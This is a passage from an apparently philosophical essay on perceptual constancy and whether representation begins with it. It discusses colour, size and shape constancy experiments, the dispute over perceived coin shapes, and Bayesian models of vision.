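| Average colour, by tinting existing objects | 93.9% to 26.6% | 85.6% to 19.4% |

(A few people did not finish every version, so the starting figures vary slightly.)

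Removing the brightest patch as a clue had only a small effect, and the drop in constancy was not statistically significant. This was surprising because many cameras and computer programs use the brightest patch to correct colour. In an earlier experiment with real objects, David Brainard and James Kraft found that constancy fell to 33 per cent without this clue. But in that experiment the brightest region also surrounded the test patch, so changing it affected the edges too. The headset may also have hidden some of the effect, because it cannot reproduce the glints that are far brighter than anything else in a natural scene.

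The changes in the last two rows gave the scene roughly the same neutral average, so they would have reduced constancy equally if the visual system simply averaged the light from every point. Gil Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that people rely on an interpretation of the scene and its objects. That may be right, but the two changes also had different effects on the lizards' immediate surroundings. These stayed much the same when objects were added, because the lizards never sat on the new objects, whereas tinting the existing objects changed the colours around almost every lizard.

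The near-collapse in the last row can be understood more simply. When green light falls on a room whose surfaces have all shifted away from green, the eye receives nearly the same light as it would from the original room under white light. The experiment deliberately created the underdetermination problem, and people saw roughly what they would have seen in the more likely of the two scenes. They still kept a fifth to a quarter of their constancy. Small objects that the experimenters had left unchanged can reveal the illumination, and so can light that bounces between coloured surfaces. In a 1992 experiment by Gilchrist and Vilayanur Ramachandran, people could tell a red room in white light from a white room in red light.

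Cohen says the leading approach in computational work is to suppose that the visual system works out the colour of the light and then subtracts it. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues, who gave a neural network the same lizard task, point out that people can have good colour constancy and still be poor at judging the illumination when asked. This does not refute the approach, because an unconscious estimate might be better than the one people can report, but it does suggest that someone can see a surface colour correctly without being able to say much about the light.

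In 2015 a photograph of a dress spread across the internet because some people saw the dress as blue and black and others saw it as white and gold. Murray and Adams (2019) review work that traces the disagreement to different implicit assumptions about the colour of the lighting. Everyone received much the same proximal stimulation, and the dress was blue and black, so the people who saw white and gold misperceived its colours.

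### Size

A chair half a metre wide spans a visual angle of about 5.7 degrees from 5 metres away and about 2.9 degrees from 10 metres. If someone carries it from the nearer position to the farther one, its image halves in width, but the chair doesn't seem to shrink by half. A visual system that registers the angle and has an estimate of the distance can recover the width by multiplying the two. With the angle in radians, 5 times 0.1 and 10 times 0.05 both give 0.5 metres. If the system estimates the farther distance as 8 metres instead of 10, the same calculation gives 40 centimetres, and the chair will look too small.

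An afterimage, the patch that lingers after someone stares at a bright light, keeps a fixed size on the retina. Even so, its apparent size grows with the distance of the surface on which a person sees it, a relation that Emil Emmert described in 1881 and that is now called Emmert's law. Suppose someone stares at a bright panel half a metre wide from 5 metres away. The afterimage looks about a metre wide on a wall at 10 metres, and about 5 centimetres wide on a sheet of paper held at half a metre. The retina is in the same state both times, so the difference must come from the distance.

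Alfred Holway and Edwin Boring (1941) measured how perceived size changes as information about distance disappears. Their observer sat where two long corridors met. Down one corridor, the experimenters placed a disc of light at distances from 10 to 120 feet (about 3 to 37 metres), enlarging it with distance so that it always filled one degree of the observer's visual field. The observer adjusted a second disc, 10 feet away in the other corridor, until it looked the same size as the first.

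At 120 feet, a disc that fills one degree is about 64 centimetres wide. An observer with perfect constancy would set the nearby disc to 64 centimetres, and one who matched only the angle would set it to about 5. With both eyes open, people's settings matched or slightly exceeded perfect constancy, and with one eye they were close to it. When people looked with one eye through a tiny hole, their settings fell well short. When the experimenters also hung black cloth along the corridor to cut out reflections from the walls and floor, the settings came close to matching the angle alone.

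Size constancy therefore weakens by degrees as people lose evidence about distance, and whether partial constancy is enough for representation depends on how one defines constancy. Perceived size also depends on what people know about objects, as it did for those who saw a Rubik's cube as larger than a die of the same width.

Scott Murray, Huseyin Boyaci and Daniel Kersten (2006) looked for the effect in the brain by showing people a picture of a corridor with two spheres that filled the same visual angle, one apparently near and the other apparently far away. The far sphere looked larger, and brain scans showed that it also activated a larger area of the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Neighbouring points there correspond to neighbouring points on the retina, so one might have expected the two spheres to activate equal areas.

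This bears on Burge's view that the earliest stages of vision only register stimulation. If activity at such an early stage already reflects how large a thing looks, it is harder to say where in the brain registration ends. But this doesn't show that registration and representation are the same. These brain scans are slow, so later areas may have worked out the sizes and sent signals back.

Burge and the vision scientist Johannes Burge have since discussed the 2006 study in *Shape, perspective, and what is and is not perceived* (2022). They warn against treating neural activity that correlates with a property as a perceptual representation of it, and think some of the study's wording could lead readers to confuse the two. They also stress that later visual areas retain information about the viewer's position. On their account, a constancy does not require the brain to discard this information.

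### Shape

A round plate 30 centimetres across, tilted 60 degrees away from the viewer, casts an elliptical image. The height of the ellipse divided by its width is the cosine of 60 degrees, which is 0.5. An oval plate 30 centimetres by 15, seen face on, casts an image with the same outline. (This ignores the slight extra distortion that comes from the far edge being further away.)

To recover the true shape, the visual system needs the slant. Dividing 15 by 0.5 gives 30, so the plate looks circular. If the visual system estimated the slant at only 45 degrees, it would divide 15 by about 0.71 and get 21, so the plate would look oval. Evidence about slant comes from shading, highlights, texture, the visible rim, the difference between the two eyes' images, and the way the image changes when the viewer moves. Using this evidence seems to take time. In 1956 Herschel Leibowitz and Lyle Bourne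 showed people a tilted disc for a tenth of a second or less, and the shape people reported matched the ellipse in the image instead of the disc.

With a longer look, people often err in the opposite direction. Around 1931, Robert Thouless asked people to report the shape of the image, and they gave a shape between the image's and the object's. Someone drawing the tilted plate may make the ellipse too round, with a ratio of short to long axis above 0.5, an error painters have to train themselves to avoid.

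So the round shape affects what people say about the ellipse, but philosophers disagree about whether people also perceive an ellipse when they look at the plate. John Locke thought that we see only the ellipse and judge that the object is round. The contemporary philosophers A. D. Smith and Eric Schwitzgebel say that a tilted coin just looks round. Others, including Alva Noë and Jonathan Cohen, think we see both.

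This matters for Burge's argument because, if people perceived the outline of the image as well as the shape of the plate, perception would represent something very close to the proximal stimulation. Some perceptual content would then not come from a constancy.

#### The experiments with coins

Jorge Morales, Axel Bax and Chaz Firestone tried to settle the question in 2020 without asking people what they saw. Morales explains the method in a discussion with Cohen (*Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*). A red book is harder to find among orange books than among green ones, because similar objects interfere with the search. If a tilted round coin looks oval in some sense, a truly oval coin should be harder to pick out beside it than beside a round coin seen face on.

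People were slower in all nine experiments. Some varied the sizes and angles of the coins or used squares and trapezoids. One showed the coins moving and made people wait a second before answering, so they had time to work out the true shapes. In two, people looked directly at real coins cut by laser. Morales and his colleagues concluded that people go on representing a thing's "perspectival shape", the shape it has from where they are, even after they have recognised its true shape.

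Burge and Burge reply that the experiments provide no evidence for this. Their main objection is that tilting a coin exposes its rim and alters its shading and highlights as well as its outline, so the delay may have nothing to do with the ellipse. People can tell the coins apart by outline when both face the viewer, but when one is tilted to give the same outline as the other, they have to rely on other, weaker evidence, which makes them slower. Burge and Burge also think better controls could not have helped, because if everything in the two images matched, nobody could tell the coins apart.

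Burge and Burge also separated the accuracy figures for the two conditions, which the original paper had reported only as an average. In the first experiment people were right 94.6 per cent of the time with the tilted coin and 98.5 per cent with the coin face on. In the experiment with the one-second wait the figures were 93.7 and 96.3, and in the last one, with real coins, 97.2 and 98.4. People were less accurate with the tilted coin in all nine experiments, and the loss of accuracy tended to be larger in experiments with larger delays (a correlation of 0.91). Burge and Burge take this to be the ordinary result of a harder task, and object to the claim that people were "not confused at all" about the true shapes.

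#### The reply

Morales and Firestone replied in *Empirical Evidence for Perspectival Similarity* (2023). They accept the accuracy figures but think the figures support their view. If people had been slower and *more* accurate with the tilted coin, they might have been taking more care. But if the tilted coin looks like the oval one, people should be slower and less accurate. As for the other differences between the coins, they argue that a visible rim or a change in shading makes the round coin easier to tell from the oval one, so it should speed people up.

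Both of these answers seem right. The remaining objection is about weaker evidence, and Morales and Firestone call it perhaps the strongest. They answer it with the wait and the real coins. The coins stayed in view for nearly half an hour, and everyone could name the shapes perfectly beforehand when there was no hurry. This makes it less likely that people were still struggling to work out the true shapes, but it does not rule it out, because someone who can identify a shape at leisure may still need longer to do so on a particular trial. Morales and Firestone say their results do not fully decide the issue.

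Even if the similarity of the outlines did cause the delay, it might have done so at a stage before perception. Cohen notes in his commentary on the experiments that reaction time covers every step from the eye to the key press, so it cannot show at which step the delay arose. According to a comment below the same discussion, it could arise in the early visual cortex, which responds to the image on the retina and takes part in visual search. If the cortex responds too similarly to the two outlines, the search will slow down whatever the person perceives, so in Burge's terms registering the ellipse would be enough to cause the delay.

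By this stage the two sides are closer than their tone suggests. Burge and Burge grant that people are commonly aware of something elliptical when they look at a tilted plate. They say people sense the ellipse without perceiving it, and that it belongs to *how* vision represents the round plate, not to *what* it represents. Morales and Firestone say this is enough for their argument, which was meant to refute philosophers who deny that the tilted coin looks elliptical in any sense. They also deny introducing a new entity between the coin and the eye. In another commentary on the exchange, Cheng, Lin and Wu take perspectival shape to be a relation between an object and a viewpoint. That would make it similar to distance from the viewer, which Burge and Burge already count as a distal property that people perceive.

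Whether vision attributes ellipticity to the plate remains open, and Morales and Firestone suggest an experiment that could help. When people glimpse a red square and a green triangle very briefly, they sometimes report a green square, because vision has combined the colour of one object with the shape of the other. If vision treats the ellipse as a feature of a tilted coin, people should sometimes report it on a neighbouring object too. If the ellipse is only part of the way vision represents the round shape, they should not. Either outcome would be compatible with the similarity that Morales and Firestone defend, but the first would be awkward for Burge, since it is hard to see how vision could give a feature to the wrong object without attributing it to anything.

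## What counts as a constancy: definitions and hard cases

If representation begins with constancy, a definition of constancy has to separate constancies from other capacities. Textbooks usually define constancy as a stable perceptual response under changing conditions. Cohen argues that nothing fits this definition exactly, because part of the response always changes, such as when we see a shadow fall on a cup. Responses also vary with what else we perceive at the time. A sweet wine, for example, tastes less sweet with dessert than on its own.

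Cohen also rejects the obvious fix, which is to define constancy as *approximate* sameness. That definition would give each case a single score between a perfect match and a complete mismatch, whereas people can attend separately to what has stayed the same and what has changed. A good definition would have to state which similarities matter, and under which changes, for everything from colour to loudness, and Cohen thinks nobody has one.

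*Colour Constancy Illumination and Matching* finds "a fundamental lack of clarity" even about what it means for a red object to look the same colour in different lights. Some philosophers hold that the experience stays the same. Others hold that it changes, and many of them attribute the constancy to something like a judgement. If they are right, constancy might be something animals do with perceptions they already have, and perception could hardly begin with it. Cohen cites some evidence against the judgement view. Goldfish, honeybees and human infants a few months old all have colour constancy, though researchers usually assume they have little capacity for judgement.

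### Weak, strong and unused constancies

Burge avoids Cohen's objection because he defines constancy by what someone represents, not by how the whole experience seems. A viewer can represent the cup as white all over and still notice the shadow. But Green, in *Structure Constancy*, points out that "representing as the same" can mean two things. In weak constancy, someone who sees the cup in the sun and later in the shade sees it as white both times. In strong constancy, they also perceive that its colour has not changed, which requires comparing the two occasions.

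Weak constancy suits Burge's threshold better. An animal would seem to need to perceive each of two colours before it could perceive that they match, so representation would begin before strong constancy. However, Cohen describes computational models that could have strong constancy without the weak kind. They compute whether a change of light could explain the difference between two signals, without computing the colour of the surface. An animal that worked this way could detect that a flower's colour was unchanged without representing which colour it was.

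Green's topic shows that the list of constancies is still open. When a friend walks across a café, her limbs turn at the joints and her outline keeps changing, but her structure seems to stay the same. Her shape itself changes, not just the viewing conditions. Familiarity with human bodies does not fully explain the effect. Elan Barenholtz and Michael Tarr showed people an unfamiliar shape and two altered versions of it. In both versions a narrow part had rotated by the same amount, but in one it rotated about its joint with the rest of the shape and in the other about its far end. People judged the version that bent at the joint to be more like the original.

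The philosopher Peter Schulte defines constancy without the word "represent". Balthazar reports in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* that, for Schulte, a perceptual state tracks a property if it stays the same while the property does, even though the stimulation varies. One of his examples is a toad with brain cells that respond to small, elongated moving objects. The cells respond to an object one centimetre high whether its image spans 2 degrees (at a distance of about 29 centimetres) or 32 degrees (at less than 2 centimetres).

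Balthazar then imagines animals that have a constancy mechanism but live where conditions never vary, so each property always produces the same stimulation. He raises this as a minor difficulty for Schulte's theory of content, but it also matters for Burge's threshold. Burge calls constancy a capacity, so these animals should count as perceivers even though they never use it. Another species in the same habitat might lack the mechanism yet respond just as the first does to everything it meets. On Burge's view, only the first species would represent anything, but we could not tell which species that was by observing their behaviour in that habitat.

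### Stability that is not constancy

Steady responses are easy to find, but a state that tracks a property must also change when the property changes. Ganson and colleagues mention a gin that still tastes of juniper after a just noticeable dilution, and a pain that goes on burning through a just noticeable change in intensity. Similarly, when the concentration of an attractive chemical rises around the bacterium *E. coli*, the cell turns less often for a while and then returns to its usual rate. That rate is about the same in a weak solution as in a strong one, so it does not track the concentration.

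Some kinds of adaptation may still produce constancy, though. Cohen lists several kinds of retinal adaptation among the explanations of human colour constancy, including the scaling of cone signals that von Kries proposed. So whether something is a constancy depends on what the mechanism achieves rather than on what type of mechanism it is.

Scientists sometimes use the word "constancy" very broadly. In *The Constancy of Perceived Motion Under Different Spectral Conditions*, Nightingale, Brown and Hammond (2025) asked 60 people in a dark room which way a field of white dots was moving. They saw the dots either with no added light or with white, blue, green or red light added by a sheet of glass. People were right 77 to 79 per cent of the time in all five conditions. The slowest speed at which they could tell the direction was also much the same, except that they did better under green light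 than with no added light.

Nightingale and colleagues conclude that motion belongs among the constancies. They cite Green's warning that some kinds of stability are not constancies, and believe their result meets his requirements. But dots drifting left still stimulate the eye differently from dots drifting right when blue light is added, so vision has no ambiguity to resolve. The experiment also measured how well people could tell directions apart, not whether the dots looked equally fast. Burge relies on science to identify the natural kinds, but "constancy" used this loosely does not pick out a single kind.

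A narrower definition would count a change in stimulation only if a change in the property itself could have caused the same change in stimulation. Ganson and colleagues describe lightness and size constancy this way. A cup's luminance falls when the cup is in shade, but a darker glaze would also lower it. Moving a chair away shrinks its image, as would replacing it with a smaller chair. In both cases the visual system has to distinguish between two possible causes of the same change. This definition excludes the cases of the gin, the pain and the coloured light, and like Adams and Maher's thin sense of "constancy", it does not presuppose representation.

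### Distance and the angle between the eyes

Ganson and colleagues use distance perception as a counterexample to Burge. When both eyes look at the same point, the angle between their lines of sight is larger for nearer points. If the eyes are 6.4 centimetres apart, the angle is about 14.6 degrees for a point 25 centimetres straight ahead and 3.7 degrees for a point one metre away. The distance is half the separation of the eyes divided by the tangent of half the angle. Beyond about six metres, where the angle falls to 0.6 degrees, it is of little use for judging distance.

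Burge treats this as one of the simplest constancies, because things of very different colours and shapes can look equally far away. Ganson and colleagues reply that colour and shape are irrelevant here. A sheet of paper also keeps its lightness when someone cuts it into a new shape, but no psychologist calls that lightness constancy. If stability through any change counted as constancy, the gin and the pain would qualify too, and constancy would no longer be sufficient for representation.

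This is a good objection to Burge's example, but there is a better example. The angle between the eyes depends on the direction of gaze as well as on distance. For a point one metre away but 30 degrees to the side, the angle is about 3.2 degrees, the same as for a point 1.15 metres straight ahead. A visual system that used this angle alone could not tell these two distances apart, so it also has to use the direction of gaze. This is the same kind of problem as separating reflectance from illumination, and solving it counts as a constancy on the narrower definition.

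According to *Reconsidering perceptual constancy*, the traditional definition limits constancies to properties that do not depend on the perceiver. This would exclude distance and direction from the viewer, but the article considers the definition too narrow.

The other half of the objection is harder to answer. The two angles determine the distance to the point where the lines of sight meet. Calculating that distance requires only geometry and no assumption about what scenes are usually like, so the distance does not seem underdetermined. Burge replies that the geometry does not show that anything is at that point, and that abnormal stimulation can cause illusions. Ganson and colleagues find no plausible argument in this reply. The appeal to abnormal stimulation does fail, because a poison could also trigger a bacterium's receptors, and by that standard every sensor would face an underdetermination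 problem.

The first part of Burge's reply is stronger than they allow. Suppose a wallpaper pattern repeats every 6.4 centimetres on a wall a metre away. If the left eye looks at one flower and the right eye looks at the identical flower just to its left, the lines of sight can cross half a metre in front of the wall, and the pattern may appear to float there. The visual system has the right distance for the crossing point, but it has treated two flowers as one. To see how far away an object is, it has to work out which parts of the two images come from the same object, and the images alone don't determine which parts those are. So seeing distance with two eyes does involve underdetermination, though not in the step where the visual system uses the angle between the lines of sight to get the distance.

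Ganson and colleagues note that a few psychologists doubt whether people use this angle to judge distance. If those psychologists are right, the human example fails, but an animal that did use the angle would raise the same questions.

### Direction and the fly's own movements

A fruit fly turns to follow movement of the scene around it. If the scene shifts to the left, the fly turns left. But turning left makes the image slide to the right, and if the fly responded to that too, it would turn back. It therefore has to distinguish movements of the scene from the effects of its own movements. Ganson and colleagues suppose that the fly's visual system does this using signals about the commands sent to its muscles. If those signals indicate a turn of 10 degrees to the left and the image has slid 10 degrees to the right, the scene has not moved.

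People face a similar problem with every movement of their eyes. *Action-based Theories of Perception* describes a theory that vision combines the image with copies of the commands to the eye muscles, or with feedback from the movements. This fits an observation Helmholtz discussed. If someone gently presses on one eye with a finger, the scene appears to jump, because the eye moved without the usual command.

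Keeping direction stable looks like a constancy even on the narrow definition, since an animal's own movement and a movement of the scene can change the image in the same way. But the visual system can get the answer by subtracting one signal from the other, so it does not have to favour one possible scene over another. The fly perceives direction if constancies are sufficient for perception, but this stability is not enough if perception requires overcoming underdetermination.

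Burge writes of similar cases, "Here we have computation without representation." According to Ganson and colleagues, he seems to think that some instances of direction constancy are not genuine constancies, and they call this ad hoc. It fits his treatment of the homing ant, but the same reasoning also casts doubt on size constancy, one of the standard examples. At close range, vision can get the distance it needs for size constancy from the angle between the eyes. If combining registered signals by geometry never produces representation, size constancy at close range may not be genuine either.

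Burge can reply that seeing an object's size also requires separating the object from its background and matching the two eyes' images, and that both require formation principles. This is plausible, but it makes overcoming underdetermination the threshold for perception, with constancy as the usual sign that the threshold has been met. The alternative is to count the fly's stability as perception. Many simple animals would then count as perceivers, since almost any animal that moves and senses the effects of movement has to tell its own movements from those of other things.

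### Smell and touch

Burge says human smell is registration. Ganson and colleagues report that he thinks the nose registers chemicals at the nostrils, with no constancies and no underdetermination problem to overcome. *A Critique of Olfactory Objects* agrees that smell has never been especially stable, and notes that philosophers who believe in objects of smell try to show that an odour stays the same in different conditions.

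There is some evidence that smell has constancies. In a 2009 experiment by Kenta Asahina and colleagues, normal fruit fly larvae approached a fruity chemical over a 500-fold range of concentrations, while larvae with only one working type of smell cell approached it over a narrower range. Since one cell can respond equally to a little of one chemical and a lot of another, recognising a chemical at different strengths requires comparing cells, much as colour vision compares cones. But Burge can accept this, because the chemical is already at the sense organ and the larvae may be tracking a proximal stimulus rather than a distal one.

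An experiment on sniffing is harder for Burge to explain. In 1978 Robert Teghtsoonian and colleagues found that an odour seems about equally strong whether people sniff gently or hard, though a harder sniff draws more of the chemical past the receptors. People apparently allow for the effort of the sniff, as the fly allows for its own turning. The property that stays constant is the strength of the odour in the air outside the nose. This is very close to the sense organ but distinct from the stimulation, and on the narrow definition the effect is a constancy. Burge could again call it computation without representation, but his view of smell would then depend on his disputed view of direction.

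Touch has a stronger claim to constancy. A finger that moves faster over cloth causes faster vibrations in the skin, but the cloth does not feel much finer or coarser. Susan Lederman found in 1974 that finger speed made little difference to how rough a grooved plate felt, although the plate felt rougher when people pressed harder. So perceived roughness seems constant across changes in speed but not in pressure. Cohen warns that researchers know far less about constancy outside vision, and that it is not clear which generalisations hold for all the senses. If Burge is right, the threshold for representation applies to each sense rather than to the animal as a whole, so the same person may represent the world by sight and touch but not by smell.

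### How much constancy is enough

The plate's constancy is only approximate, as human constancy usually is. Early Gestalt psychologists, who studied perception as an organised whole, spoke only of a *tendency* towards constancy. The philosopher Gary Hatfield argues that railway tracks appear to converge, though less sharply than their image in the eye does. *Stability by Degrees* reviews a neglected tradition in psychology which holds that percepts systematically fail to match physical facts and are stable only to a degree.

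Suppose a chair half a metre wide moves from 5 to 10 metres away and then looks 45 centimetres wide. Without constancy, it would look 25 centimetres wide. One could say that vision represents the chair's width and is wrong by 5 centimetres, or that it correctly represents some other property, a mixture of width and visual angle. Burge would choose the first description, because widths matter to what people do and no animal has any use for the mixture. He then has to accept that perception is often slightly wrong, but this is not a serious problem, since a ruler that has shrunk a little still measures length.

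Deciding where representation begins is harder. If constancy evolved gradually, some animal had 1 per cent of it, and it is not obvious why that animal should count as representing when its parents did not. Burge could answer that what matters is the kind of process, even if its results are poor. But Cohen concludes that even the constancy of a single property, such as lightness, results from several mechanisms that work over different distances and times, some closer to thought than others. Familiarity, for example, helps people see the colours of common fruit and vegetables as more constant, but constancy does not require it. If these mechanisms evolved separately, no single process marks the beginning of representation.

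### Perception as a cluster of properties

Taylor (2019), in *Fuzziness in the Mind*, argues that perception itself has no sharp boundary. Most philosophers of biology have given up the idea that a natural kind needs a set of properties that all and only its members have. A widely held alternative, from Richard Boyd, is that a kind is a group of properties that tend to occur together because of shared mechanisms. A member can lack some of the properties, and in borderline cases there may be no fact about whether something belongs to the kind.

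Taylor's group of properties for perception includes at least four: the state comes from the senses, involves constancy, belongs to the individual and is available to attention. A state can have some of these properties without the others. One man with blindsight, known as GY, responded faster to a target in the blind part of his visual field when a cue had appeared at the same place. He said he could not see the cue, but it had attracted his attention. Another, TN, walked down a corridor full of obstacles without hitting them. But tests on a third, DB, suggested that he lacked even the basic processing that colour constancy requires. Taylor concludes that it is indeterminate whether people with blindsight perceive things in the blind area. Burge counts them as perceivers because of their constancies, so DB's result is a difficulty for his view, though it concerns only colour in one person.

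Constancy can also occur without conscious perception. In a 2014 experiment by Liam Norman and colleagues, a coloured ring followed a disc so quickly that people did not consciously see the disc. Yet they identified the ring's colour faster when it matched the colour of the disc's surface rather than the wavelength of the light coming from it. This suggests that their visual systems had allowed for the lighting. But the philosopher Ian Phillips argues that the effect may belong to a process inside the visual system rather than to the person.

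Taylor's conclusion holds only for those who accept the cluster view, and he notes that Burge does not clearly commit himself to every kind having necessary and sufficient conditions. Burge could also accept that perception has no sharp boundary but insist that representation has one. That would be strange for someone who thinks perception is the first form of representation. He would have to explain how a state could definitely have accuracy conditions when it is indefinite whether the state is a perception, or else accept that having accuracy conditions can be indefinite too. Bacteria would still clearly lack perception, since they have neither constancies nor attention, but some simple animals might be borderline cases.

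## Accuracy conditions in vision science as evidence for representation

Even if perception has no sharp boundary, Burge's argument needs a science that cannot explain percepts without mentioning their accuracy. The best candidate is a family of models that treat vision as estimating distal properties from uncertain evidence. These models use Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities, and predict both what people see correctly and the errors they make.

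### A bump or a dent

When a grey disc on a screen is light at the top and fades to dark at the bottom, most people see a bump, although the same image could come from a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. Psychologists have long explained this by saying that vision assumes light comes from above.

Bayes' rule makes the explanation exact. For a hypothesis H about the scene and an image E:

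P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the image arrives. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of getting this image if the hypothesis is true. P(E) is the probability of getting this image at all. The result, P(H | E), is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the image.

Suppose the prior for light from above is 0.8, and bumps and dents are equally common. A bump lit from above then has a prior of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and a dent lit from below has a prior of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Either would produce the image, so each has a likelihood of 1. The other two combinations would make the disc dark at the top, so their likelihood is 0. The probability of the image, P(E), is therefore 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, and the posterior for the bump is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

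If the disc is really a dent and the lamp is on the floor, the image is the same, so the calculation again gives 0.8 for a bump. The model therefore predicts that people will see a bump where there is a dent, even if their visual system is working properly.

Even when the posterior probability of a bump is 80 per cent, a viewer sees the disc as one definite shape, so a model also needs a rule for getting from the posterior to a single percept. The philosopher Michael Rescorla, in *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2024), explains that most models use the estimate with the best expected result, given how bad each kind of error would be. Others sample at random in proportion to the posterior, so the viewer would see a bump 80 per cent of the time.

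The same approach explains why objects seem to move more slowly when their contrast with the background is low. In 2002 Yair Weiss, Eero Simoncelli and Edward Adelson proposed a prior that favours slow speeds. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the prior centres on zero with a variance of 100, and the eye measures a speed of 10 degrees per second. If contrast is high and the measurement has a variance of 25, the best estimate is 10 × 100 / (100 + 25), or 8 degrees per second. If low contrast raises the measurement's variance to 100, the estimate drops to 5. According to Rescorla, this model explains a range of motion illusions that previously had no common explanation.

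### Colour constancy as estimation

In colour vision, the unknowns far outnumber the measurements. *Bayesian color constancy* (Brainard and Freeman, 1997) considers a scene with ten surfaces under one light. If the spectrum is divided into 31 bands, the light and surfaces together have 341 unknown values, but the three types of cone supply only 30 measurements.

Brainard and Freeman use a simpler puzzle to explain how to choose an answer. Two numbers between 0 and 4 have a product of about 1, and all pairs are equally probable beforehand. The numbers could be 0.5 and 2, or 0.4 and 2.5. But 1 and 1 has more nearby pairs with almost the right product than any other solution does, so it is the answer most likely to be roughly correct. Averaging all the possibilities gives 1.3 and 1.3, but their product is 1.7, which does not fit the evidence. Luminance is also a product, so the visual system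 has to solve a problem of the same form.

They took their priors from measurements of coloured papers and a standard description of daylight, and tested the method on simulated scenes of eight surfaces. It estimated the light better than the other methods they tried, including one that assumes surfaces average to grey. When most of the surfaces were bluish, both it and the grey-average method made errors, but its errors were smaller.

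No people took part in these simulations, so they show only how colour constancy *could* work. Brainard, Longère and colleagues later compared the method with people's judgements in 17 computer-generated scenes (*Bayesian Model Of Human Color Constancy*). In each scene, people adjusted a patch until it looked grey. One scene had a yellowish light and a new background surface, chosen to reflect the same light to the eye as the original background did under neutral light. People's colour constancy was poor in this scene, and the method also misjudged the light.

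With a prior based on 10,760 measurements of daylight, the method predicted people's settings slightly better than the assumption of perfect constancy did (an error score of 0.0114 against 0.0157). The score fell to 0.0044 when Brainard and colleagues adjusted the prior to fit the settings and took more of the image data from near the patch. The adjusted prior allows a much wider range of lights than natural daylight does. They do not know why, but it may be because light in real scenes often bounces off other surfaces first. A prior that researchers fit to people's answers is weaker evidence than one they measure in the world, although Brainard and colleagues did use the same few numbers for all 17 scenes.

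### Changing the prior

In 2004 Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Marc Ernst tried to change people's assumption that light comes from above. They let people see and touch things in combinations that indicated light from an unusual direction. Rescorla reports that this rapidly changed the shapes people saw, and also how light or dark surfaces looked. In the disc example, if the prior for overhead light fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the probability of a bump would fall to 0.4, so the disc should look like a dent. The change in lightness especially supports the Bayesian explanation, because a single assumption about lighting would affect both shape and lightness. If people had only learned a new response to shaded shapes, there would be no reason for lightness to change too.

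Researchers can also design illusions by running a model backwards to find the input that would produce a chosen estimate. *Designing Perceptual Puzzles by Differentiating Probabilistic Programs* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduces the idea with an unreliable thermometer. Summer highs in San Francisco average 70 degrees Fahrenheit with a standard deviation of 5, and the thermometer's error has a standard deviation of 2. If it reads 100, the best estimate of the temperature is 95.9. For the best estimate to be 100, the thermometer would have to read 104.8.

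For colour, they wrote a short program that describes scenes of coloured pencil erasers under a single light. They searched for images that would make the program infer colours as far as possible from the true ones. Most of the 30 searches ended in one of three types of image, and they picked two of each type by hand. They recruited 60 people to report the erasers' colours in these six images and in comparison images that the search had rated as poor illusions, and kept the answers of the 35 who passed attention checks. People largely agreed about the comparison images but gave widely different colours for the six illusions.

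Chandra and colleagues expected people to disagree about the colours because their assumptions about lighting differ, as they apparently did for the photograph of the dress. Someone whose assumptions match the program's should get the colours wrong, while others may get them right. The results fit this explanation, but the team did not measure participants' assumptions, so they could not test whether these predicted which colours each person saw. They also designed illusions of size and facial expression but did not test them on participants. They judged that only about a tenth of the face illusions worked, mostly because the program was better than people at reading expressions in strange lighting.

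### From successful models to real states

Rescorla argues that these successes are evidence for representational states. An illusion is an inaccurate perception, so anyone who studies illusions already assumes that perceptions can be accurate or inaccurate. The models explain illusions using further states, such as a prior for overhead light or for slow movement, and scientists identify these states by what they are about. A theory's explanatory success is a reason to believe it is at least roughly true, as with subatomic particles in physics, so the success of Bayesian models is a reason to believe that the states they describe exist. Rescorla calls this position intentional realism in *Bayesian Models*, an interview with 3:16 AM.

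Instrumentalists about these models reply that a model can predict well even if its terms don't name anything real. In support, Ned Block cites an experiment on pea plants. The experimenters divided each plant's roots between two pots with the same average level of nutrients, but the level was steady in one pot and variable in the other. When the average was high, the plants grew more roots in the steady pot, and when it was low, they grew more in the variable one. This pattern is rational by the standards of decision theory, since gambling makes sense when the safe option is not enough to live on. Yet a pea plant has no nervous system and presumably doesn't represent probabilities. Block thinks evolution could likewise have produced perceptual systems that behave in a Bayesian way without representing probabilities.

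Rescorla agrees about the peas but points out that nobody has a Bayesian model of root growth, let alone one that makes exact predictions about many different effects. He also argues that realists can explain why people's responses shift as their surroundings change. In one experiment, people travelled a set distance in virtual reality and then tried to reproduce it. Their estimates were biased towards the average distance in that session, even though they got no feedback once the few practice trials were over. Realists can explain this by saying that the prior shifted to match recent experience. Block answers that whatever imitates a prior might also imitate a change of prior, and Rescorla replies that this is only a possibility until someone works it out in detail.

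In this experiment, though, a mechanism that averaged each new distance with the recent ones would produce the same bias, and with suitable weights this average is exactly what Bayes' rule gives. It is difficult to say whether such a mechanism has a prior or only behaves as if it had one. The realist argument also depends on the Bayesian approach being better than its rivals, which Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann reject in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*. They argue that the approach is no simpler, more unifying or more rational than the alternatives, and that it is contentious whether the evidence favours it overall.

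### Whether content does any work

The philosopher Frances Egan accepts that vision computes but denies that content is part of the theory. As Rescorla presents her view, a computational theory specifies the mathematical function a mechanism computes, and talk about what the mechanism's states represent is a gloss that helps connect the computation to what we want to explain. Rescorla objects that the mathematics depends on our choice of units. An estimated speed of 5 explains nothing until we know whether it means metres or feet per second. Changing the units changes the numbers but not the speed that the state represents, and the same probability curve could also describe a prior for sizes. Egan answers that a device can add without being committed to base-ten notation.

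Egan's answer has some force. She can agree that the mathematics alone does not tell us what a state is about, because she thinks the gloss does. Scientists could identify the states by patterns of neural activity instead of by what they are about, and explain how a dent lit from below came to produce the same activity as a bump lit from above. Their explanation would leave out only that the viewer was wrong. So the disagreement is partly about whether a science of vision has to explain mistakes or only responses. Psychologists who study illusions normally set out to explain mistakes.

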